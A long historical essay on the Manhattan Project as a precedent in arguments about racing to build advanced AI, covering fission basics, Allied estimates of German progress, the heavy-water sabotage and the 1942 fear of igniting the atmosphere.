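# Building the atomic bomb before Germany as a precedent for racing to build AI

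## What choice did the atomic scientists think they faced?

The American-led Manhattan Project, with British and Canadian partners, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Several of the physicists who pressed for it had fled fascism in Europe, and they wanted the bomb mainly because they thought Hitler might get one. They also came to worry that building it could lead to an arms race after the war and, for a time in 1942, that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Both sides now often cite the project when arguing over whether a country should hurry to build very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before a rival does.

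### Fission, reactors and bombs

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 92 protons and 146 neutrons. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons.

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two lighter ones. A neutron that enters a uranium-235 nucleus can split it into two roughly equal pieces. The products together weigh slightly less than the original nucleus and neutron, and the missing mass becomes energy according to Einstein's formula E = mc². Fission also releases neutrons, usually two, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official history for the US Department of Energy. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release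 more neutrons, in a chain reaction. If every fission sets off two more, the number of fissions doubles at each step, and after about eighty doublings every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium has split.

Real lumps of uranium do worse than that, because many neutrons escape through the surface without hitting anything. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction can keep itself going. Early in the war nobody knew the critical mass of uranium-235, which mattered a great deal because a bomb had to fit into an aeroplane. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940), put it at about a pound in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. The British government's MAUD committee estimated ten kilograms in 1941. An American committee, reporting that November, would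 say only that it lay between two and a hundred kilograms. Frisch and Peierls sketched a simple design in which two pieces, each below the critical mass, would be kept apart and then brought together quickly to set off the bomb.

Reactors and bombs both run on chain reactions. In the reactors of the 1940s, a material such as graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier isotope of hydrogen) slowed the neutrons down. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so even natural uranium can sustain a reaction if the pile is large enough, and operators can hold it at a steady rate. Such a pile is far too big to drop as a bomb. Slow neutrons also wouldn't work in a bomb, because the metal would blow apart before much of it had split. A bomb therefore needs fast neutrons, which require material in which nearly every nucleus will fission.

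Two materials could fuel an atomic bomb. One was uranium-235, which had to be separated from uranium-238. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by only about one per cent, so separating them was an enormous job. By Gosling's account, a single instrument of the kind available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. The other material was plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified in February 1941. A reactor could produce it from uranium-238, which turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons. Chemists could then extract the plutonium from the uranium because it is a different element.

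Fusion, which powers the sun, joins light nuclei into a heavier one and, like fission, releases energy. It needs temperatures of millions of degrees, which a fission bomb produces for an instant.

### From Berlin to Hiroshima

The main dates are these.

- December 1938: The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover the fission of uranium in Berlin.
- August to October 1939: Albert Einstein, with the help of the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard, writes to President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb is conceivable and that he believes Germany is supporting the research. Germany invades Poland before the letter reaches the President. Roosevelt sets up a small committee.
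- July 1941: The MAUD committee reports that a bomb is feasible and could be ready in about two years.
- 9 October 1941: Roosevelt tells Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime science office, to find out whether a bomb can be built and at what cost.
- December 1941: Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, and the United States enters the war.
- June to September 1942: Roosevelt approves the building of plants. The army founds the Manhattan Engineer District, which gives the project its name, and puts Leslie Groves, an army engineer, in command.
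- 2 December 1942: Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
- 7 May 1945: Germany surrenders.
- 16 July 1945: The project explodes a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, the Trinity test.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft drop a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* concludes that no single decision created the project, and this seems right. Cameron Reed reports that the official historians of the US Atomic Energy Commission place the fundamental decision at the meeting of 9 October 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to move fast but to stop short of production until he had further authority. Approval of plants followed in June 1942, and of full production facilities in December. This sequence matters for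 judging whether building the bomb was reasonable, because the people involved had different evidence in 1941, 1942 and 1944.

Several other people come up repeatedly. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs, and Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany, headed its theory division. Arthur Compton led both the American committee that failed to determine the critical mass and the Chicago laboratory where Fermi worked. Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, cared more about fusion than fission and raised the concern that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come over with the British, left the project before it finished. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and a founder of quantum mechanics, was the German scientist who worried the Allies most. He was a leading scientist in the Uranverein, or "uranium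 club", Germany's wartime fission research effort.

### Danger on both sides

Frisch and Peierls argued in their memorandum that no shelter would give effective large-scale protection against an atomic bomb, and that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of another one. Separating the uranium would take months even if all went well, so they thought that waiting for proof of a German bomb would mean starting too late. They wanted production to begin at once, even if Britain never meant to attack anyone with the bomb.

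Walker writes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that it is hard to imagine the American government spending what it did without credible reports of a German uranium project. He thinks the German project matters to history more for how other people perceived it than for anything its scientists did.

Building the bomb had its own dangers. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the fusion might then spread through the whole atmosphere, an event called atmospheric ignition. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Bethe thought this very unlikely, but for a while his colleagues took it seriously enough that Oppenheimer travelled from California to discuss it with Compton.

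The other, slower danger was a postwar arms race. Bush and Roosevelt had already discussed postwar control of the bomb in October 1941, and in September 1944 Bush and his deputy James Conant urged international agreements to prevent such a race. The fullest warning came in June 1945 from a committee of Chicago scientists that included Szilard and Seaborg. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because the basic physics was common knowledge and Russian scientists had understood it by 1940. Without an agreement, the race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

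A choice of this kind is a two-sided catastrophic choice, in which acting and refraining each carry some chance of catastrophe, so wanting to avoid catastrophe does not settle what to do. By contrast, someone who wants to run an experiment out of curiosity should skip it if it might kill thousands and little would be lost by not running it. The atomic scientists could not use caution that way because they saw a possible disaster either way. The table lists what they feared.

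| | Germany gets a bomb | Germany does not get a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| The Allies build | Both sides have it. The Allied bomb may deter Hitler; if it does not, both sides lose cities. The first explosion might ignite the air. Any survivors face an arms race. | Nobody needed the bomb against Germany, but it now exists. The first explosion might ignite the air. An arms race follows the war. |
| The Allies hold back | Hitler alone has a weapon against which there is no defence and no counter-threat. A German explosion might ignite the air. | The war ends without atomic bombs. Other countries still know the physics and may build them later. |

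No single person had everything in this table in mind at once. Fear of Germany came first, in 1939. The ignition worry dates from 1942, and most of the written warnings about an arms race come from 1944 and 1945, when the bomb was nearly ready. "Build" and "hold back" also simplify the options people had. In October 1941, for example, Roosevelt gave instructions to do the research and leave production for later, which falls somewhere between the two rows.

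Ignition of the atmosphere appears in three of the four cells. If a fission bomb could set fire to the air, it would do so whoever exploded it, so Allied restraint would remove the danger only if Germany also failed to build a bomb or chose not to. Allied work on a bomb could also have made a German one a little more likely. Frisch and Peierls urged secrecy because even a rumour that the Allies were interested in separating uranium might start a German scientist thinking along the right lines.

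The table has no probabilities, and the scientists had to get theirs from two very different sources. Ignition was a question of physics. A theorist could work on it with pencil and paper, a colleague could check the result, and a laboratory could in principle measure any missing data. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, but the answer did not depend on anyone's intentions and would be the same the following year.

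Physics could show that an atomic bomb was possible, but only intelligence could show whether Heisenberg and his colleagues were making one. Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had no information that anyone else had thought of the same idea. Because the theory was in print, they reasoned that Germany might be developing the bomb, and they warned that a separation plant might be too small to attract notice. The best they could suggest was to watch the uranium mines under German control and any German purchases of uranium abroad. Such evidence is patchy, an enemy can hide or fake it, and it goes out of date as soon as he changes his plans.

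### The case in arguments about AI

Both sides of the AI debate now claim the precedent. Supporters of racing argue that a dangerous technology should be built quickly because a worse actor will otherwise build it first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation to oppose it. Many advocates of racing are aiming for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes their view that a coalition of democracies should get there first and use its lead to protect liberal democracy from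 authoritarian states armed with the same technology.

The comparison is appealing because AI, too, may present a choice with risks on both sides. Advocates of a race fear what an authoritarian rival would do with superintelligence if their own side held back. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that races may still lose to its rival, that the race could start a war, and that it could end in loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system.

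Opponents of racing use this history in two ways. Some accept the comparison and draw a warning from it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Allies' misjudgement of German progress as a mistake that a government AI project must not repeat, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) makes a similar point about an alleged AI race with China. Others think the comparison is a poor one. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, blames nuclear analogies for misdirecting AI policy. The White House has tied its own AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project, and Adam Tooze (2026), in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), objects that the comparison sanitises the present danger.

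Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including several that draw on the years between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, examined why the physicists of those years kept building something they thought so dangerous, and found their reasons "eerily similar" to some that AI developers give now.

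## Why did the Allies believe Germany might get the bomb first?

Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in Germany and published their results, and by January 1939 physicists across the United States were discussing them. To judge the danger, the Allies needed to know whether the German government took uranium seriously, whether Germany had the people and materials for a bomb, and how far the work had got. They had good evidence that the government was interested and that Germany had the means, but they knew almost nothing about its progress. Most of the alarming dates for a German bomb that circulated in Washington in 1942 came from American guesses about how far Germany should have got by then.

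### Signs of German interest

The idea of a uranium weapon appeared in print in Germany before the war. In June 1939 the physicist Siegfried Flügge asked in the journal *Die Naturwissenschaften* whether nuclear energy had a practical use, and suggested that fission research could lead to weapons. He repeated the argument in a national newspaper in August. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, lists the articles among the evidence that worried American scientists. They showed that German physicists had thought of a bomb, but since Flügge was writing about it openly, he was probably not yet building one in secret.

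According to Preston (2016), in *The Nazi Atomic Bomb*, a conference in Berlin on 29 April 1939 led to a ban on exporting uranium compounds. In a letter dated 2 August, Szilard and Einstein told Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. This was the letter's main piece of intelligence. Einstein (1939) suggested that Germany might have acted because the son of a senior official in its foreign ministry worked at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin, where scientists were repeating American experiments on uranium. The son was Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist and a close friend of Heisenberg's. In the passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reprinted, Einstein called very powerful bombs conceivable but far from certain, and he imagined one arriving by boat and destroying a port.

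He was right to infer that somebody in Berlin thought uranium mattered. But a government might stop exports because it wanted a bomb, or only because a professor had told it that uranium could be valuable. Britain had no bomb project when Henry Tizard, who chaired the British committee on the science of air defence, urged ministries to keep uranium out of German hands, as Preston also reports.

Reports about the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute were better evidence. Americans who came home from Europe in the summer of 1939 described a large group there working on separating uranium isotopes. Peter Debye, the Dutch head of its physics institute, reached the United States in January 1940 and said that the authorities had forced him out and kept him from knowing what went on inside. But he had noticed that practically everyone in Germany who knew about atomic physics or isotope separation was going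 in and out of the building. In May the *New York Times* reported that German scientists in the field had orders to drop all other research. According to Houghton, an American officer who accompanied the German army into France said he had met a German who was trying to recruit French physicists because the German ones were all busy with atomic research.

These accounts came from different people and agreed with one another, so the Allies had good reason to conclude that Germany had an official uranium project, and they were right. But none of the accounts showed how big the project was or whether its members were trying to make a bomb.

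### People and materials

In the summer of 1939 Heisenberg toured the United States, where old friends at several universities urged him to stay, but he refused every offer. Most of these friends decided he was a German nationalist at heart and feared his loyalty would extend to building a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who had hosted him for a week in Michigan, later wrote that everyone in physics knew only Heisenberg could be the brains of a German uranium project. Germany also had Hahn, who had worked on poison gas in the First World War, and specialists in isotope separation such as Paul Harteck and Klaus Clusius.

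Heisenberg deserved the respect he was given, but people inferred too much from it. According to Houghton, his one real weakness was experimental work, and building a bomb would depend more on factories than on new quantum theory. Many of his former colleagues were by then on the Allied side. His feelings about Germany were also weak evidence of what its government had asked him to do.

Germany's conquests gave it access to uranium and to equipment for nuclear research. Czechoslovakia had the most productive uranium mine in Europe, at Joachimsthal. In Belgium the German army reached stocks of uranium ore from the Congo, and the Allies assumed that it had captured hundreds of tons, perhaps thousands. Paris and Copenhagen had cyclotrons, which German laboratories had lacked. These machines accelerate particles and fire them at nuclei.

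The most specific clue was heavy water. In 1940 the Germans took over the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork in Norway, the only working heavy-water plant in Europe, and increased its output. In December 1941 the American chemist Harold Urey reported, citing British sources, that the Germans were making a paraffin with heavy hydrogen from Norway. Compton thought the paraffin could only be meant for slowing neutrons in a reactor.

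That was a good inference about a reactor, but getting from a reactor to a bomb depended on plutonium. The British MAUD Committee (1941) had thought heavy water useful only for processes unlikely to have any immediate value in war. By 1942 the Americans expected to make plutonium in reactors, so the Norwegian heavy-water plant looked much more dangerous to them. They could only guess whether German scientists had seen the connection.

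### The case for starting without proof

Frisch and Peierls had no news of German progress when they wrote in March 1940. They expected a bomb to have the force of a thousand tons of dynamite, and they saw no defence except the threat of using a similar bomb. Because that bomb would take months to make, they argued that Britain had to start before it knew what Germany was doing.

Frisch and Peierls conceded that quite possibly nobody in Germany had yet realised that separating the isotopes would make a bomb possible. This does not defeat their argument, which is about timing and needs only a serious chance of a German bomb, but they did not say how big that chance was. The same reasoning would apply to any terrible weapon that an enemy could conceivably build, so a government that accepted it also had to ask what the weapon would cost and how likely it was to work. Frisch and Peierls could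 say only that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive". They wanted the bomb as a deterrent, because they doubted that Britain could use a weapon whose drifting radioactivity would kill so many civilians.

The MAUD Committee wrote that it had begun with more scepticism than belief, but by July 1941 it had concluded that a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would equal 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost some £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee had very little to report about Germany. It knew that the Germans had taken a great deal of trouble to get heavy water, and thought they might since have seen its limits. It also thought the British line of work would probably occur to "any capable physicist". The committee gave a further reason for the bomb that did not depend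 on Germany, which was that no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon even if the war ended first.

American reviewers reached the same conclusion more slowly. In the spring of 1941, *Report of the Uranium Committee*, from a committee under Compton, advised that the United States must not let an enemy be first to put fission to military use. The committee gave no estimate of German progress and thought atomic bombs were unlikely to be available before 1945. Refugee physicists were more frightened. According to the Nuclear Museum, they believed Germany had a two-year head start and might have a usable weapon as early as 1942 or 1943. By September, Conant had changed his mind. "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first," he told his colleagues, according to the Nuclear Museum.

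### The estimates of 1942

Fear of a German bomb rose sharply in the first half of 1942, mainly because of American progress. Scientists at Berkeley had found a promising way to separate uranium-235, Seaborg had shown how to extract plutonium, and a working reactor seemed close. Houghton argues that this success was alarming because the Germans could presumably do whatever the Americans could.

American evidence that a bomb was possible was a good reason, as far as it went, to think a German bomb more likely. The chance of a German bomb is the chance that anyone can build one during the war, multiplied by the chance that Germany succeeds if it is possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a physicist in 1941 put the chance that a bomb was possible at one in four, and the chance that Germany would then succeed at one in two. The chance of a German bomb would be one in eight. If American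 experiments raised the chance that a bomb was possible to four in five, the chance of a German bomb would rise to two in five, without any news from Germany.

The scientists also had reason to think they had wasted time. The first government grant for fission research was $6,000, and Groves later put total spending up to November 1941 at about $300,000. In the spring of 1942 Conant told Bush that if the Germans were hard at work, they might be ahead by as much as a year, "but hardly more". He noted that Germany had started in 1939 with the same facts as everyone else, still had plenty of competent scientists, and had seized a ton of heavy water. Intercepted messages also showed that it had told its agents in America to find out about atomic weapons. Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* quotes his warning that three months' delay might be fatal, because a dozen bombs on England could open the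 way to an invasion.

Others estimated when Germany might have a bomb. Houghton quotes or reconstructs most of these estimates. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian refugee physicist, wrote a memorandum that was still secret in 2013, and its conclusion is known only from other accounts. The last row comes from Bush (1942), *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, a report to the Vice President and the military leadership.

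| 1942 | Who | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Conant | Germany ahead by a year at most | Same starting date, able scientists, heavy water, intercepted messages |
| 20 June | Wigner | Material for at least one bomb, probably several, by summer 1943 | American production plans |
| 22 June | Compton | German bombs falling in 1943, a year before American ones are ready | What Americans knew about plutonium |
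| 26 June | Urey | A full-scale German separation plant by summer 1943 | A year's head start and American building times |
| 15 July | Compton | A German reactor already running for two or three months | An "apparently reliable" report |
| 15 December | Bush | Germany perhaps six months or a year ahead; a weapon in 1943 highly improbable | The American timetable |

Urey's letter shows how caution could lead to such a date. He thought it "unsafe to assume" that the Germans had been less efficient than the Americans, and then called it reasonable to assume that they had a year's start. An American plant would take two more years, so a German one should be running in one year. Compton reasoned in much the same way when he wrote that the Germans "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943" if they knew what the Americans knew, adding that "we dare not discount their knowledge".

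Intelligence analysts call this mirror-imaging, the assumption that an enemy will act as one would act oneself. It turned the German programme into a copy of the American one with an earlier starting date:

German date = American date − assumed head start

In May 1942 American project leaders hoped to have six bombs by July 1944. If Germany was a year ahead, it would reach that point in the summer of 1943. By December Bush saw a good chance of American production only by the first half of 1945, and this delay in the American schedule moved the implied German date to the first half of 1944. Bush wrote that he was judging by the American schedule, that "almost no real information" was available, and that comparisons were close to pure speculation. He welcomed technical obstacles, as long as both sides had to meet them, because a longer race would give the Americans time to catch up.

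The Allies would have formed a different picture of Germany's progress if they had judged it by the early American effort. Between 1939 and 1941 the United States had Einstein's warning, excellent physicists and enormous industry, but the government had done little more than set up a committee and provide a small amount of money. Forecasts of when Germany would have a bomb did not allow for the possibility that its government was just as slow. There was some excuse for this, because Germany was already at war and many scientists believed that a dictatorship could move faster than a democracy. But nobody had checked whether this was true of Nazi Germany.

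Groves, who took charge of atomic intelligence in 1943, worried that the Germans might find an easier method than the Americans were using. Oppenheimer warned one of Groves's officers that a German might separate isotopes "in his kitchen sink". Groves thought that the Germans could make plutonium faster by ignoring safety and exposing Jewish prisoners to the radiation. These concerns were reasonable, but a different method could also have been slower, and in Houghton's account that possibility got much less attention.

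The claim that Germany had a running reactor was weaker than any of this. On 1 June Szilard told Compton of a report that the Germans had achieved a chain reaction. He had heard it from a friend, John Marshall, who had heard it from a son of the physicist Friedrich Dessauer, who had apparently heard it from his father. Six weeks later Compton told Conant of "apparently reliable information" to the same effect, which may well have been the same story. Starting from a rumour, Compton then guessed how long the reactor had been running and used sound arithmetic to work out how much radioactive material a much larger one could produce each day.

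### What silence could mean

After 1939 the Allies heard very little from German physicists about uranium. This could have meant that the Germans were keeping their work secret, or that they had little work to keep secret.

A sudden lack of publications can be strong evidence of secret research. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed in 1942 that nobody was publishing on fission, or even citing his own discovery in the field. He correctly concluded that the Americans must have a secret project. He could infer this because American physicists had been publishing eagerly on the subject, and nothing else obvious explained why they would all stop.

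The war was an obvious explanation for the lack of news about German bomb research. It had cut off normal contact between scientists on the two sides, and the Gestapo made spying dangerous, so the Allies would have heard little whatever the Germans were doing. Suppose the Allies had a 95 per cent chance of hearing nothing if Germany had a large bomb project, and a 90 per cent chance if it had only modest laboratory research. Hearing nothing would then raise the odds of a large project over modest research by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06.

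The Allies gave too much weight to the lack of information about German uranium research. They were getting a good deal of information about German rockets, so hearing little about uranium looked like a sign of exceptional secrecy. But rockets need test flights, which people on the ground can see, whereas uranium research happens indoors.

German journals later smuggled out through neutral countries should have been reassuring, because they contained articles by prominent scientists on atomic physics and isotope separation that American censorship would have suppressed. According to Houghton, American scientists decided that the Germans had published the articles as a trick. That was possible, but if silence was evidence of a bomb project, open publication had to be at least weak evidence against one, so it was a mistake to treat both as signs of a bomb.

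A direct search was also inconclusive. In the summer of 1942 Bush tried to find German production plants by looking for unusual supplies of electricity and cooling water. He had given up by September, because an atomic plant could draw its power from the existing grid without a conspicuous new power station. The British had identified scientists and raw materials but had found nothing that tied them to the large industrial effort a bomb would need. This was some evidence that no such effort existed, but not enough for anyone to relax, because a plant could easily have escaped notice.

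### Reasonable fears and worst cases

Given the evidence available in 1942, the Allies were justified in believing that Germany might build a bomb first. Germany knew the physics, had a state uranium project and held the necessary raw materials. It could also plausibly have been up to a year ahead, since the Americans had been slow to start. Conant said such a lead was possible if the Germans were hard at work, and Bush also acknowledged the uncertainty.

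Wigner, Compton and Urey forecast that Germany could have atomic bombs in 1943. They assumed that the Germans had discovered everything the Americans had, had met no worse obstacles, and had received full government support from early on. Each assumption was possible, but all three together were a worst case. The same summer they made these forecasts, German officials were deciding that they could not have a bomb in time for the war.

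Roosevelt approved Bush's plan for large-scale development on 17 June 1942. Hershberg reports that Bush had copied Conant's views into it word for word. The three dated forecasts in the table came between three and nine days later, so the decision rested on the more careful estimate that Germany might be ahead by a year at most. The frightening forecasts had more influence on the later efforts to gather information about the German project and slow it down.

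### Vemork, radioactive poisons and D-Day

The fear led to some extreme proposals. In October 1942 Bethe and another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, heard that Heisenberg would lecture in Zurich and proposed that Weisskopf go there and kidnap him. The military turned the plan down. Groves later recommended bombing the Berlin institutes, and the request to the Army's Chief of Staff described killing the scientists there as "particularly advantageous".

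Vemork was the main target. In November 1942 the British sent a raiding party by glider, but the gliders crashed in Norway, killing most of the men, and the Germans executed the survivors. On the night of 27 February 1943 a small team of Norwegians got into the plant and, without any casualties, blew up all eighteen cells that concentrated the heavy water. British intelligence reported that the plant would be out of action for two years and a day later cut the estimate to twelve months, but the Germans repaired it by April.

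Groves then pressed for an air raid, and on 16 November 1943 about 140 American bombers attacked. They destroyed the power station but left much of the heavy-water plant untouched. The Germans decided to move production to Germany. On 20 February 1944 a Norwegian agent's explosives sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water across Lake Tinnsjø. By Houghton's count, 26 of the 53 passengers and crew drowned, all of them Norwegian civilians.

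Every attack also risked showing the Germans what the Allies thought important. After the February raid, a Swedish newspaper and then the *New York Times* linked heavy water to a new kind of explosive. Urey, who had discovered heavy hydrogen, had to assure science editors that heavy water had no military use. When the bombers attacked Vemork in November, other aircraft hit targets elsewhere in Europe to disguise the purpose of the raid.

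The Allies also feared that Germany could attack without an atomic bomb, by using aircraft to scatter intensely radioactive material from a reactor over a city. In 1941 Compton had listed this as perhaps the earliest military use of fission, possible from 1943. In July 1942 he warned Conant that the Germans might attack in this way within months. He calculated that once they had a reactor of 100,000 kilowatts, they could make radioactive bombs daily, each of about 100,000 curies. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium.) Any factory hit by these bombs would be uninhabitable for months.

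This calculation assumed a reactor far more powerful than Fermi's pile in Chicago, which gave off less than a watt when it first ran in December 1942. Even so, a rumour went round the Chicago project that Hitler would drop radioactive material on the city that Christmas Day, and some of the scientists sent their families to the country.

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies again worried that the Germans might use radioactive material to contaminate the troops crowded into English ports or the beaches where they were going to land. The precautions were code-named Operation Peppermint. According to Houghton, some American officers carried Geiger counters on D-Day, and army doctors had orders to look out for radiation sickness. No radioactive attack came. Preparing for this worst case was sensible, since it took only a few instruments and a warning to doctors, and nobody had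 to believe that an attack was likely.

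## Could an atomic bomb have set fire to the air?

Neither an atomic bomb nor a hydrogen bomb could have set fire to the air. The physicists who first raised the question, in July 1942, did not know this, and some of them were badly frightened for a short time.

### The alarm of July 1942

That month Oppenheimer brought a few theorists together at Berkeley to decide whether an atomic bomb was feasible. They met in two rooms at the top of Le Conte Hall from the second week of July, according to HistoryNet. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) lists Bethe, Teller, Robert Serber and Emil Konopinski among those present. According to the traditional account, the group quickly settled the question of the fission bomb and spent the rest of the meeting on a hydrogen bomb. Fermi had suggested in 1941 that the heat of a fission explosion might make deuterium,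 a heavy isotope of hydrogen, fuse.

Teller then wondered what the same heat would do to the air. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe told the story. Teller pointed out that two nitrogen nuclei could collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy. Oppenheimer thought this a terrible possibility and went to tell Compton. Bethe worked out whether the nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller was soon convinced, and that Oppenheimer was too once he got back.

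In other versions, Bethe rejects the idea even faster. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes a 1982 interview in which he claimed not to have believed it "from the first minute". In a version told at Los Alamos National Laboratory, he went away, came back an hour later and said "rubbish". These accounts all date from decades later, when everyone knew that Bethe had been right. They agree that he saw almost at once that Teller had assumed fusion was far easier than it is. But without any measurements of nitrogen fusion, Bethe's estimate could not completely rule out Teller's idea.

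Sources disagree about when Oppenheimer went to see Compton. Nautilus dates the trip to July 1943, with Oppenheimer leaving from Los Alamos, while Wiescher and Langanke write that he took the train from Berkeley in the summer of 1942. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Bethe also put the episode in 1942, and recalled that Oppenheimer was away while the Berkeley group was still discussing Teller's question. Oppenheimer wrote his summary of the Berkeley meeting on 20 August 1942. Bethe also described Compton as Oppenheimer's superior, which fits 1942, because by July 1943 Oppenheimer was running Los Alamos and answered to Groves.

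Compton was on holiday at Otsego Lake in Michigan. He collected Oppenheimer from the station and drove him to the lake, where they could talk privately. Compton was a good person to ask because the danger depended partly on how quickly a ball of very hot air would radiate its energy away, and he had won a Nobel Prize for his work on how X-rays scatter off electrons. By his later account, they decided that the bomb work had to continue, but that experiments would be needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. Physicists at the University of Notre Dame then used an electron accelerator for secret experiments on radiation. According to Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, the results confirmed Compton's estimates of the energy loss.

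Bethe said Compton never saw his calculations and kept worrying. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had put the odds of disaster at slightly less than three in a million, but Bethe rejected that figure.

The Germans had a similar worry that year, though theirs, unlike Teller's, was about runaway fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked Heisenberg whether a fission chain reaction might go on for ever, and got no clear answer. Speer recalled that Hitler did not like the idea of ruling over "a glowing star". According to Nautilus, the worry probably had little to do with Germany's failure to build a bomb.

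### The wartime calculation and LA-602

The exact calculation that the Manhattan Project relied on before the Trinity test is not public. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on ignition in 1943, but nobody has published it. The detailed calculation now available is LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed in August 1946, a year after Trinity. It stayed secret until the 1970s.

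The wartime calculation probably looked much the same. In a 1938 paper on stars, Gamow and Teller had worked out how to calculate fusion rates in a hot gas, and LA-602 uses their method. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that "science and common sense" had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, because energy losses would exceed gains at any temperature.

But the work done before Trinity may have been less secure. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". He was trying to show that a hydrogen bomb would not ignite the air, so he had some reason to make the earlier test look riskier. Still, he had worked on the problem from the start. LA-602 cannot show exactly how strong the case against ignition was at the time of the test.

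### Gain against loss

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared two rates. A patch of very hot air gains energy when nuclei in it fuse, and loses energy when it gives off radiation. The reaction can spread only if

energy gained from fusion per second > energy lost per second

in each new region that it reaches. If the losses are greater, the air cools and the reaction dies out. The ignition temperature, if there is one, is the temperature at which the gain catches up with the loss.

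The three did not know some of the quantities they needed, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure. This let them reach a firm conclusion without good data, because if air would not burn even with absurdly reactive nitrogen, it would not burn with real nitrogen either. But if their exaggerated figures had shown the air igniting, they would have learned very little and would have had to measure the real values.

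Physicists often give both energies and very high temperatures in millions of electronvolts (MeV). The fission of one uranium nucleus releases about 200 MeV. A temperature of 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees. A nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air to only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke, so the temperatures that worried Teller were tens of thousands of times higher.

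### How much energy nitrogen could supply

Nitrogen-14 was the obvious fuel. It makes up most of the air, and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen, carbon or the rare gases, so they have more energy to release.

Two nitrogen-14 nuclei can fuse in several ways. They might merge completely into silicon and give off a gamma ray, but this is rare, and the gamma ray would carry its energy out of the hot air. More often, the protons and neutrons rearrange into two new nuclei. The most energetic of these reactions produces magnesium-24 and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases up to 17.7 MeV. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, although many would release less.

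Two nitrogen nuclei have to touch before they can fuse. Each contains seven positively charged protons, so the nuclei repel each other strongly. This repulsion creates an energy barrier, called the Coulomb barrier, that is between 8 and 9 MeV high. Nuclei with less energy can still occasionally get through by quantum tunnelling, but the chance falls extremely fast as the energy drops. The standard formula gives nuclei that collide with 5 MeV roughly one chance in a few thousand of getting through, and those that collide with 1 MeV about one chance in 10³².

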